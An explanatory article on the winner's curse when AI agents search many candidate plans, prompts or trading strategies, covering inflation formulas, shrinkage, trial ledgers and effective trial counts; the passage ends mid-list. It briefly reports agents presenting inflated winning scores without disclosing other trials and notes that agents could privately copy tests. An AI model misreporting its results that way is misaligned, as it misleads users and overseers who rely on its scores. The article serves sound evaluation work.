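# Correcting for selection when evaluating AI-generated plans and strategies

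## Why the best of many candidate plans looks better than it is

Correcting for selection means adjusting a measured result to account for someone having picked it out of many. When a person or a program measures several options imperfectly and reports the best measurement, that measurement is on average too high. Researchers in finance, who test trading strategies on past prices, developed practical corrections for this. The same problem now arises with AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, because an agent can write many plans, test them all and keep the one with the highest score.

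Such an agent works in a loop. The language model proposes a candidate, such as a plan, a trading strategy, a prompt or a piece of software, and the system scores it on test tasks, in a simulator or against past data. Each scoring that could affect the final choice is a trial, and the score that decides the choice is the selection score. If the candidate beats the previous best, the agent keeps it. The model usually receives some of the results before it writes the next proposal. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, find this keep-if-better step in prompt optimizers, in agents that revise their own memories and tools, and in searches that rewrite programs. Research agents use it too. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that enters machine-learning competitions. Eight workers write and modify solutions in parallel, and a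 separate program scores each solution on data whose answers are hidden from the workers. High-scoring solutions are more likely to become the starting point for new ones.

### True value and error

Suppose an agent has written four plans for handling customer requests, and each would succeed on 60% of requests in the long run. That long-run average on fresh tasks is a plan's true value, and nobody can observe it directly. The agent runs each plan on 16 test requests. By chance, the plans get 8, 9, 10 and 12 right, so their selection scores are 50%, 56%, 63% and 75%. The agent keeps the fourth plan and reports 75%, but that plan will succeed on about 60% of fresh requests.

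Every selection score is a sum of two parts:

selection score = true value + error

If someone names a plan before the test, the error in its score averages out to zero over many repetitions. The test in the example was sound, and the four scores average 61%, close to the truth. The bias comes from taking the maximum. The fourth plan finished first because its error was large and positive, while a plan with a negative error was unlikely to be the one the agent reported. The winner's inflation is its selection score minus its true value, which is 15 points here.

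Candidate plans usually differ in true value, so a plan is more likely to score highest if it is better or if the error in its estimate is lucky. The agent sees only the combined score and can't tell how much of it is luck. Luck accounts for more of the winner's lead when the errors are large compared with the real differences between the plans. It also accounts for more when there are many candidates, because an extreme error is more likely among more estimates.

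The error has several sources. A small set of test tasks may happen to suit one plan. A language model's output varies between runs, so the same plan can succeed on a task in one run and fail in another. In machine-learning work, the random division of data into training and test portions also adds error. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that inferior solutions can survive selection purely because of a favourable random split.

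Statisticians call the effect the winner's curse, a name also used in auction theory. When contractors bid for a job with imperfect estimates of its cost, the lowest bid tends to come from a firm that underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the version that affects anyone who ranks options by estimated value and picks the top one. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) explains it with options that are all worth zero and whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. With three such options, the highest estimate averages 0.85, even though each estimate on its own is unbiased.

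Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the highest-scoring option may well be the right one to choose, but it is a mistake to expect its true value to match its score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the two matters formally. One quantity is the distance between the winning estimate and the chosen option's own true mean, which corresponds to inflation as defined above. Another is the distance between the winning estimate and the true mean of the option that is truly best.

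In an agent's loop, though, the choice can also be wrong, because each new candidate competes with an incumbent that may already be good. Hu and Tang let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items, which played no part in producing or choosing it. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. When most proposals are harmful, one that scores well on a small test is quite likely to be a harmful proposal whose score was inflated by chance.

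The same researchers measured the effect in GEPA, an existing tool that improves a program's instructions by having a model reflect on its failures. When GEPA had 16 items to select on, its own scores improved by 18.8 points on a task of classifying bank customers' questions, but the improvement on held-out items was 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. On school mathematics problems, GEPA's scores showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was in fact 0.9 points worse than the one it started from. These findings do not contradict the published results of GEPA's developers, who used separate test sets.

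### Why finance met the problem first

A backtest simulates a trading strategy on past market data to calculate the profits and losses it would have made. Analysts usually summarise the result with the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what a government note pays) divided by the standard deviation of its returns. They annualise the ratio by multiplying it by the square root of the number of returns in a year. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 0.05% a day on average, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

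Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, distinguish in-sample performance, measured on the data used to design a strategy, from out-of-sample performance, measured on data that had no part in the design. The in-sample Sharpe ratio of the best strategy in a search is therefore a selection score. Its out-of-sample ratio is an estimate of its true value, at least while the market keeps behaving the same way.

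Backtesting became much less expensive, but the historical data remained limited. A gigabyte of storage cost $10,000 in 1990 and about a penny by 2018, according to *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018). Yet for many of the measures that investors care about, there were only about 55 years of good data on shares, or fewer than 700 monthly observations. Financial researchers have to wait for new data because they can't rerun an experiment to collect more, as physicists can with an accelerator. Even a simple idea also has many variants. *Finance Is Not Excused* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2021) takes the rule "buy on one fixed day of the month and sell on another" and counts 435 choices for the two dates alone, before anyone has decided which shares to buy or how to weight them. The paper adds that competition makes profitable strategies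 rare. Most candidates in a search are therefore close to worthless, and much of their ranking is due to luck.

As a deliberately absurd example, Arnott and colleagues searched thousands of strategies that buy or bet against shares according to the letters in a company's ticker symbol. The one they present bought companies with S as the third letter and bet against those with U. From 1963 to 2015 it earned nearly 6% a year beyond what its exposure to the market would explain, did well in the financial crisis and needed little trading. It even did better in the second half of the period than in the first. A researcher who had found it in the earlier data would therefore have seen it hold up in the later data, but among thousands of meaningless rules, a few will do well in both halves by chance.

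The pattern also appears in exchange-traded funds. In a study cited by Bailey and López de Prado, the strategies behind funds launched in the United States between 1993 and 2014 had average excess returns of about 5% a year in backtests before launch and about 0% afterwards. Other investors may have copied real advantages until they disappeared, but Bailey and López de Prado think it more likely that most such discoveries were false from the start. Practitioners have long made a rough correction for this. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) reports that investors commonly cut a backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Bailey and López de Prado object that the rule has no scientific basis, because a worthless strategy can reach any Sharpe ratio with enough trials.

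### False positives and two error rates

Besides asking how far inflation moves a strategy's score from the truth, evaluators can ask whether the strategy works at all. They usually test this with a p-value, the probability that a strategy with no real advantage would produce a result at least as good as the one observed. Many researchers accept a result when its p-value is below 5%. Under that rule, a useless strategy has a one in twenty chance of passing, and such a pass is called a false positive.

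The 5% chance of a false positive applies to a single test. If a researcher tests 20 useless strategies on independent data, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore about 64%. Similar strategies tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this rate, though seldom to 5%.

The false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the positive results, is a more lenient standard. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates really work, and a test passes 80% of working candidates and 5% of useless ones. On average, 8 working candidates and 4.5 useless ones will pass, so the false discovery rate is about 36%. The family-wise error rate for the same search is about 99%. A false discovery rate of 36% may be acceptable for a shortlist that will be tested further. But someone about to stake money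 on a single winner needs to know how likely that winner is to be useless, and a p-value calculated as if it were the only candidate tested doesn't give that probability.

A strategy with real merit can also look stronger in testing than it will be in use. Arnott and colleagues consider these exaggerated positives even more common than false positives.

### What agents change

People selected the best of many results long before AI agents existed, and they did not always disclose it. Bailey and colleagues complained in 2014 that financial analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. An agent makes this omission easier because it runs its trials before anyone sees a score, and the person who asked for a strategy may receive one plan and one score, with no sign that there were others.

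The trials are also very cheap. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had language models propose trading strategies, backtest them and revise them based on the results. A search through a hundred candidates took between 28 and 80 minutes and cost about $1.80 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or about $6.80 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Gençay ran 16 of these searches without correcting for the number of trials, and all 16 reported a winning strategy. On later data that the search had not used, the 95% confidence interval for the winner's Sharpe ratio included zero every time. The agent's report of a winner was therefore no evidence that it had found one, although, as Gençay acknowledges, the intervals were wide enough to hide a modest advantage.

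Running many trials does not necessarily inflate the best score by much. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly trains a model, gets its score on a fixed validation set, and then reports the best model and its score. In principle, the agent could tune its models to the particular examples in that set. The paper examines why the gap between reported and true performance nevertheless stays small in ordinary machine-learning research.

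### Related problems, and the case of a proof checker

Two other problems can make a score too high regardless of how many candidates the agent tried. A model that memorised the test's answers during training will score too well even if it submits a single plan. A test that measures the wrong thing can give an accurate, repeatable score that has little to do with what the user wanted.

Telling such causes apart can take an experiment. Earlier research agents got worse as their searches went on, and their developers attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the decline in agents that scored themselves on data splits they had chosen. When the researchers fixed the splits and hid the answers, the decline disappeared. They concluded that it was caused by noise in the scoring, including lucky splits, and not by the agents memorising the data.

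Selection does no comparable harm when the check has almost no noise. A proof checker, for example, is a program that verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic. If an agent writes ten thousand attempted proofs and the checker accepts one, that proof is as sound as if the agent had written it first. The checker gives the same verdict every time it is run, and it checks the whole theorem rather than a sample of cases. Barring a bug in the checker, there is no error for selection to favour. The number of attempts still matters for estimating how often the agent succeeds.

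Software falls somewhere in between. Fifty automatic tests cover only a sample of the inputs a program will receive in use, so an agent that tries enough programs can find one that passes all fifty but fails on many other inputs. The tests still look as reliable as a proof checker, because a program that passes them today will normally pass them again tomorrow.

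## How large the inflation is

Under a few simplifying assumptions, a short formula gives the expected inflation of a search's winner.

### The highest of many noisy scores

In the simplest case, every candidate has the same true value and the scores differ only through error. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. If a single score falls below x with probability F(x), the highest of N scores does so with probability F(x)^N, because all N scores must be below x. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses this to show why the average of the highest score, called the expected maximum or κ, rises once there are two or more candidates.

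For two candidates, κ is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For three it is 0.85, as in the earlier example of three equal options from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their table gives 1.03 for four options and 1.54 for ten. κ is 2.51 for a hundred candidates and 3.24 for a thousand. According to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019), there appears to be no exact formula for every N, so statisticians calculate κ numerically.

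The growth is slow because large normal errors are so rare. The chance that one error exceeds x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). The largest of N errors tends to lie near the level that only one error in N exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N and solving for x gives

κ ≈ √(2 ln N)

For a hundred candidates this comes to 3.03, well above the exact value of 2.51, and the approximation improves only slowly as N grows. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives a correction term that lowers the estimate for a hundred candidates to 2.56.

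The rough version is still useful as an upper bound. The same paper notes that the expected maximum of N normal errors can't exceed √(2 ln N) times their standard deviation, even if the errors are correlated. The winner's error is at most the largest error in the search, so the bound also applies to the expected inflation, whatever the candidates' true values are.

### When the candidates really differ

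Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of error apart, the winner is the truly best option 73% of the time, and its score is still 0.54 standard deviations too high on average. The gap has to reach two standard deviations before inflation drops to 0.21. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures, after a reader noticed an error in the original simulation. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54, and showed inflation falling too quickly as the gap widened.

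An agent's candidates have unknown true values, so it is more practical to describe them by their spread. Suppose the true values are normally distributed around a mean m with standard deviation s, and the errors are independent of them with standard deviation e. The variance of the scores, σ², is then s² + e². The share of that variance that comes from real differences is

h² = s² / σ²

The highest of N scores averages m + σκ. Of a candidate's lead over the mean, only the share h² is real on average, so the winner's true value averages m + h²σκ. Subtracting one from the other gives

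inflation = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Hu and Tang, who derive this formula for self-improving language models, note that the same arithmetic applies in animal breeding. When a farmer breeds only from the heaviest animals, the offspring inherit only a fraction of their parents' advantage. That fraction is h², the heritability of the trait.

Suppose an agent writes 100 plans whose true success rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. It tests each plan once on that plan's own set of 50 pass/fail tasks. The error in a score then has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points, and the rest follows:

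- σ = √(5² + 6.9²) = 8.5 points
- h² = 5² / 8.5² = 0.34
- winner's expected score = 60 + 8.5 × 2.51 = 81%
- winner's expected true value = 60 + 0.34 × 8.5 × 2.51 = 67%

The inflation is 14 points. The search was still worthwhile, because a plan picked at random would succeed on only 60% of tasks. If the plans had all been equally good, the inflation would have been 17 points and the search would not have improved the true success rate.

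The same calculation for other searches, with the mean and true spread unchanged, gives these results:

| Plans | Tasks per plan | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 73.1% | 64.5% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 81.4% | 67.3% | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 87.7% | 69.5% | 18.2 |
| 25 | 200 | 72.0% | 68.1% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 200 | 75.3% | 70.3% | 4.9 |

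Testing 25 plans on 200 tasks each takes 5,000 test runs, the same as testing 100 plans on 50 tasks each. The 25-plan test produces a slightly better winner and much less inflation, although the winner's measured score is lower. The figures for 1,000 plans are a little too high because the bell curve includes impossible pass rates above 100%.

### Shrinking the winner's score

The correction that matches this formula moves a score part of the way back to the mean of all the candidates:

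corrected score = mean + h² × (score − mean)

In the example, a plan that passes 41 of its 50 tasks scores 82%, and its corrected score is 60 + 0.34 × 22, or about 67.5%. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. Smith and Winkler proved that if a decision-maker ranks options by estimates of this kind, the expected disappointment is zero, provided the assumed distributions are right.

The number of candidates affects how high the winning score is likely to be, but it does not appear in the correction. A plan that scores 82% has the same expected true value whether it beat four rivals or 99, as long as the mean and h² are the same.

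A user can calculate the mean and h² from the scores of all 100 plans, but not from the winner's score alone. The scores in the example would have a variance of about 73 squared points. Pass/fail error on 50 tasks accounts for 48 of them, which leaves 25 for real differences between plans.

This estimate is uncertain even with 100 plans, because chance variation could put h² at 0.23 or 0.42 and the winner's corrected score at 65% or 69%. With ten plans, the uncertainty about the total variance is larger than the variance due to real differences between plans, so we can't tell from the scores whether the plans differ at all. *Valuing Winners* accordingly recommends shrinkage mainly when there are many options whose true values plausibly come from one common distribution. Ben-Haim questions where the necessary distributions would come from, and explores a different rule, which favours whichever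 option can tolerate the largest errors and still meet a minimum requirement.

### Which value to estimate

Anyone about to use the winning plan needs to know its true value, which averages 67% in the example. Someone deciding whether to pay for more testing may care more about the highest true value among the 100 plans, which averages 60 + 5 × 2.51, or about 72.5%. The winner falls short of this by 5 points on average, because a plan with a lucky score often outscores the best one.

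*Valuing Winners* calls this shortfall regret and links the quantities by an identity:

(score − selected plan's true value) = (score − best plan's true value) + regret

In the example this is 14 = 9 + 5. Subtracting 14 points from the winning score gives the right average for the selected plan, but it understates the best plan by 5 points.

A correction can also make the choice worse. Suppose two plans truly succeed on 60% and 70% of tasks, and an evaluator tests each on 50 tasks. If the evaluator uses all the results to choose, the worse plan wins about 15% of the time. To avoid bias, the evaluator could use half the results to choose a plan and the other half to estimate its success rate. The worse plan would then win about 23% of the time, and the average regret would rise from 1.5 to 2.3 points.

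*Valuing Winners* compared such methods in simulated experiments with two options. Cross-fitting was the best way to estimate the selected option's value with little bias, unless the options were far apart. It chooses an option on each half of the data, scores that choice on the other half and averages the two results. A method based on resampling the data was better for estimating the value of the truly best option when the difference between the options was small or moderate. The uncorrected scores were the best basis for choosing, and they also estimated the better option's value well enough when it was clearly better. In simulations modeled on data from a commercial platform for website experiments, where 82% of the variants had no effect, choosing by the uncorrected scores again gave the lowest regret with two to ten variants. An evaluator can therefore choose by the uncorrected scores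 and report a corrected estimate of the chosen option's value.

A developer who runs the same search repeatedly can also estimate the average true value of the plans it returns. In the example, that average is also 67%, but the true value of the plan from any one search varies around it by about 4 points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that this average is the right basis for comparing systems that tune their own prompts. Their method, SIREN, takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate set of test items in two. It uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure their weighted average score.

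In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, however, the weights vary little with score. A candidate that scores 80% gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one that scores 60%, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. They acknowledge that this may differ from the value of the candidate the search would have returned.

### Inflation in self-improving systems

Hu and Tang also measured how inflation depends on the number of selection items. In each round of their self-rewriting loops, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a fixed selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction (greedy acceptance). After 20 rounds, they compared the final instruction's selection score with its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

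The main study used Qwen2.5 models of two sizes and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers wrote down the design and their hypotheses before the first run, and ran each version of the loop eight times for each of four combinations of model and task.

With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy across the four combinations. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three combinations and narrowly missed significance on the banking task.

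Larger selection sets did not always produce better instructions. On TREC, the smaller model's real gain rose from 14 to 24 points when the set grew from 16 to 256 items, but on school mathematics there was no detectable benefit. On the banking task, loops with 16 items raised their selection-set scores by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, well within the noise.

GEPA's overstatement persisted in longer runs. After 2,250 scorings on TREC, GEPA's apparent gain with 16 selection items was 45 points, but its real gain was 18.5. With 256 items, the apparent gain was 17 points and the real gain was 19. The smaller set did not make GEPA's results detectably worse, probably because it allowed a much wider search. GEPA had accumulated 91 candidate programs with 16 items and only 9 with 256. When GEPA started from an already good program, its scores with 16 items implied gains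 of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, writes a fixed set of instructions before searching among them, so a larger selection set does not reduce the number of ideas it can try. On TREC, its real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points with the larger set, and the overstatement fell from 5.5 to 0.7 points. On the banking task with 16 items, it returned programs that scored 5 points above the original during selection but were actually 1.6 points worse.

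Hu and Tang tested how well the formula predicts such numbers by applying it to the changes that loops adopted in their first round. They added the condition that a loop adopts a change only if it appears to help, which inflates scores even with just one candidate. A rewrite that is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of error passes 16% of the time, and its error then averages about 1.5 standard deviations.

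With 16 items, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 points and the observed overstatement averaged 9.1. The prediction was much less accurate for single combinations of model and task, where it was sometimes off by 4 to 6 points. In later rounds, when a loop had already chosen an instruction on the same items, each adopted change was overstated by 5.2 points, less than the predicted 9.7, possibly because a new instruction had to beat the current one's already lucky score. For GEPA, where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size.

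The researchers also tried three stricter rules for adopting a change. One used a standard significance test. Another, select-then-confirm, chose a rewrite on half the selection items and required it to win on the other half too. The third adopted a change only if its estimated gain was still positive after shrinkage based on a mean and spread from a pilot study.

None of the corrections reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the shrinkage rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance-test rule rejected so many useful rewrites that it lost 7 to 12 points on TREC. The study could have missed a small benefit, since it had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 3.2 points from the shrinkage rule.

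The shrinkage rule had looked better when the researchers tested single decisions on fresh items. In that test, it gained 0.77 points per decision over greedy acceptance, mostly by adopting fewer changes (8% of the time instead of 44%). But it was hardly better at telling good rewrites from bad ones. Of the changes it adopted, 59% were harmful, about the same share as under greedy acceptance.

### Noise between runs of the same agent

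Hu and Tang's tasks needed only a short answer to each question. An agent that works through many steps adds more noise, because a small difference early in a run can change everything after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions. They tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts in total.

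The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though the agent and the tasks stayed the same. With randomness set to zero, one agent still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%, because rounding and processing requests in batches can alter a model's output. In one example, two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged slightly. One then searched a single file, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

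The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If a developer runs ten equally good versions of an agent once each, this variation alone will make the highest scorer look about 2.3 points (1.54 × 1.5) better than it is. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be only this noise. They calculate that a developer needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

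Repeated runs remove only part of the error. For an agent that solves about 35% of problems, the score from a single run on 500 randomly chosen problems has a total standard deviation of 2.1 points. Differences between runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which accounts for about half of the variance. The other half comes from which problems are in the test, so rerunning the agent on the same problems can't reduce it. The 6.9 points in the 100-plan example include both kinds of error, because each plan attempts its own tasks once.

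### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that true values follow a bell curve, and a few disastrous candidates can break that assumption. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans truly succeed on 62% of tasks and ten broken plans succeed on 42%. The mean is still 60%, and the true spread of 6 points makes h² about 0.43. The winner will almost certainly be one of the 90 working plans, with a score of about 79%. Shrinkage reduces this to 68%, but the true value is 62%. The estimate is still too high because the true spread comes entirely from the gap between working and broken plans, while the winner's lead over the other working plans is noise.

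Hu and Tang found such disasters among the models' rewrites. When the effects had heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, the bell-curve formula overstated how much of the winner's lead was real. Its average error in predicting that share was 6.4 percentage points, and using the actual distribution of effects cut this to 3.4. A single outstanding plan causes the opposite problem, because shrinkage treats part of its real advantage as luck. Heavy tails in the errors are worse, since the largest error then grows faster with N than √(2 ln N). Unlike pass/fail scores, the returns of a trading strategy have no natural limit to prevent this.

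Unequal testing causes a different problem. Suppose plan A passes 17 of 20 tasks (85%) and plan B passes 312 of 400 (78%), and both come from the same population as the original 100 plans. A's h² is only 0.17, so its corrected score is 64%, while B's h² is 0.81 and its corrected score is about 74.5%. Using a single h² for all candidates would have left A ahead, and a search that does this tends to favour the plans it has tested least. *Valuing Winners* therefore gives each option its own weight.

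Errors that all the candidates share are harder to correct. If every plan faces the same 50 tasks and those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. The order of the plans may not change, and shrinkage doesn't remove the error because it pulls scores toward a mean that has risen too. Correlated errors reduce the average inflation, although in any one search the shared error remains in the reported score. Smith and Winkler illustrate the reduction with two equal options, each equally likely to look too good or too bad by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the winner looks too good 75% of the time, but if they are identical, this falls to 50%.

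Hu and Tang found that across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops overstated their total gain by 10.8 points on average. Shrinkage based on the loops' own records reduced the average overstatement to 0.7 points, but for individual combinations of model and task, the corrected gains ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Hu and Tang attribute this to errors that the candidates shared.

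Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 new items removed the bias and increased the loop's evaluation budget by only a tenth. The typical error (root mean square) of the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred new items.

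## Counting the trials behind a result

The expected inflation in the winner's score depends on the number of candidates, and shrinkage requires the losers' scores as well as the winner's. Both corrections therefore need a record of everything the agent tried, and someone has to decide what to include.

### What counts as a trial

A trial is one evaluation of a candidate, if its score could have influenced what someone selected or reported. In the earlier example of 100 plans, a trial is one plan's run through its 50 tasks, so the search has 100 trials rather than 5,000. A plan the agent discarded for its low score still counts as a trial, because the agent would have kept it if the score had been high.

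The same reasoning applies to a plan that the agent abandons halfway. If the agent stops after 20 tasks because the plan has passed only six, that counts as a trial, because the plan would have remained a candidate with better luck on those tasks. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to trading strategies. Its system gives each search a fixed budget of chances to declare a success. Abandoning a strategy does not return its share of the budget, and reviving it later uses a further share.

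A bug fix adds a trial if anyone saw a score before the fix. If the program crashed without producing a score, only the rerun counts. But suppose a plan scores 42%, and the developer looks for a reason, finds a bug and gets 58% on the rerun. Both runs count as trials, because the developer might not have looked for a bug if the faulty version had scored 75%.

A plan that the agent rejects without running is not a trial, because it never receives a score. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, describes a trading system in which software checks every proposal before testing it. The checks rejected 20 of the 100 strategies that Claude Sonnet 5 proposed, and those 20 did not count as trials. But if an agent rejects a plan after a quick run on five of the test tasks, that run does count.

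A developer's earlier runs count as trials if they used the same test tasks. If a developer tries 30 prompts by hand and gives the agent the best one as a starting point, a search of 100 more brings the total to 130 trials. If the earlier runs used different tasks, luck in those scores can't carry over to the new test.

If an evaluator changes a prompt after seeing its results, the revised prompt is a new candidate, and scoring it adds a trial to those already counted. Five runs of an unchanged plan count as one trial with less noise if the evaluator averages their scores, but as five trials if the evaluator reports only the best score.

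Trials are hardest to count when a model learned the idea from published research. Suppose an agent proposes buying shares that rose over the past year and tests the rule on prices from 1990 to 2015. The model may have been trained on papers that recommend the rule because it did well in those same years, after their authors had tried many others. The agent has run one trial, but its result also reflects luck from an unknown number of earlier ones. CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, lists trials inherited from past research among the obstacles to correcting backtests. Nobody can reconstruct the number of inherited trials, so the practical remedy is to test the idea on data produced after the model was trained.

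At the other extreme, Gençay counts a strategy as a single trial if someone specified it before seeing any results. He also left one tested strategy out of the count, a deliberate cheat that used the next day's prices and had a Sharpe ratio of about 35. The agent could not have selected it, and its extreme score would have distorted the measured spread of the other scores.

### Keeping a trial ledger

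A trial ledger is a system's own record of every trial in a search. Its most important feature is a single entry point for evaluation. Gençay's agent cannot write code. It builds a strategy by calling approved tools, and one evaluation function then tests the strategy and records the result. The agent has no other way to get a score, so the count does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. In his later experiments, a search through 100 candidates usually produced 102 to 104 entries, because the ledger also included the initial plan and some trials from before the search.

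The ledger stores each strategy's series of returns as well as its score, because an evaluator needs the full series to work out later how similar the strategies were. For plans outside trading, the equivalent is a record of which tasks each plan passed and failed.

Benhamou and colleagues add a fingerprint for each candidate strategy. Before any new results arrive, the system packages everything that determines the strategy's trades, including its code, parameters, list of assets and assumed trading costs. The standard SHA-256 function turns this package into a short identifier. Identical packages always give the same identifier, and even a small edit almost certainly gives a different one, so an auditor can check that the strategy in the final report is the version the system registered. The fingerprint does not show that the strategy is good, and the system must keep the full package because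 nobody can recover it from the identifier.

A fingerprint for a customer-service plan would need to cover the prompt, the tools, the model version and its settings. If a company updates the model without changing its name, the fingerprint will stay the same even though the candidate has changed.

In this design, new entries never overwrite old ones. Failed strategies stay in the record, as do scores later found to rest on faulty data. Corrected data go in a new entry. If the system crashes and repeats an update, it returns the stored result instead of counting the same evidence twice.

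A ledger covers only the evaluations that pass through it. A developer can test ideas in a separate program, or run ten searches and report only the one that succeeded. The ledger for that search would be complete, but the report would omit the other nine. Agents that write and run their own software may also be able to copy the tests and run them privately. The machine-learning agent AIRA2 prevents this by keeping the answers where its workers can't reach them. Gençay argues that his design would work for coding agents and scientific research, but he has not tried it outside finance.

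An incomplete ledger is still useful, because going from 100 to 200 independent trials raises the expected maximum only from 2.51 to 2.75 standard deviations. In the 100-plan example, where the error in a score has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, omitting half of 200 trials would understate luck's contribution to the winning score by less than two points. Presenting the winner as the only candidate would understate it by up to 19 points.

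### Why near-copies add little luck

Suppose an agent changes "Hello" to "Hi" in a plan and runs both versions on the same 50 tasks. They will pass and fail almost the same tasks, so the errors in their scores will be almost identical and choosing the higher score will gain almost nothing. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which positively correlated noise cancels in the score differences that decide the winner.

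The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would produce as much luck as the actual, correlated ones. Suppose the 100 plans are really five ideas in 20 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea pass and fail exactly the same tasks. The search then has only five chances to be lucky. The expected maximum falls from about 2.5 standard deviations to 1.2, which changes the results as follows:

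- winner's expected score: from 81% to 70%
- winner's expected true value: from 67% to 63%
- inflation: from 14 points to 6.5

The reported score is more accurate, but the search also found a worse plan because 95 of its 100 tests were of rewordings that could not improve the result.

The same effect reduces overfitting to machine-learning benchmarks. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that models built for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, agree on far more images than their accuracy alone would imply. They proved a limit on overfitting that depends mainly on the size of a small set of representative models, rather than on the total number of models. The total still appears in one term, but its effect shrinks as the similar models approach complete agreement.

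### Three ways to estimate the effective number

The simplest estimate is the Kish formula, which comes from survey sampling. If every pair of N scores has errors with correlation ρ, the effective number is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula measures how precise an average is. Correlated errors do not cancel out well, so the average of N correlated scores is only as precise as the average of N_eff independent ones. As N grows, N_eff approaches a limit of 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to panels of language models that judge answers. With an average correlation of 0.39, nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

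In practice, evaluators put the average of all pairwise correlations into the formula. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026), which applies the formula to professional esports, treats a single correlation as reasonable for formats of 12 to 15 matches but has no evidence that it holds for trials fifty apart. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, reject the assumption of a single correlation for backtests, where versions of the same strategy tend to be highly correlated and different strategies much less so.

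A second family of estimates uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue λ measures how much of the candidates' total variation lies along one independent direction. The participation ratio turns them into a count:

N_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For 100 independent candidates, every eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 and the participation ratio is 100. For five independent ideas with 20 identical versions each, five eigenvalues are 20 and the rest are zero, so the ratio is 5. The participation ratio equals the Kish formula with the average squared correlation in place of the average correlation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses a participation ratio to measure how diverse a panel of judges is, and calculates a separate effective number for the panel's accuracy.

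López de Prado and Lewis instead sort strategies into groups and count the groups:

1. Calculate the correlation ρ between the returns of every pair of strategies.
2. Convert each correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), so that identical strategies are at distance 0 and exact opposites at distance 1.
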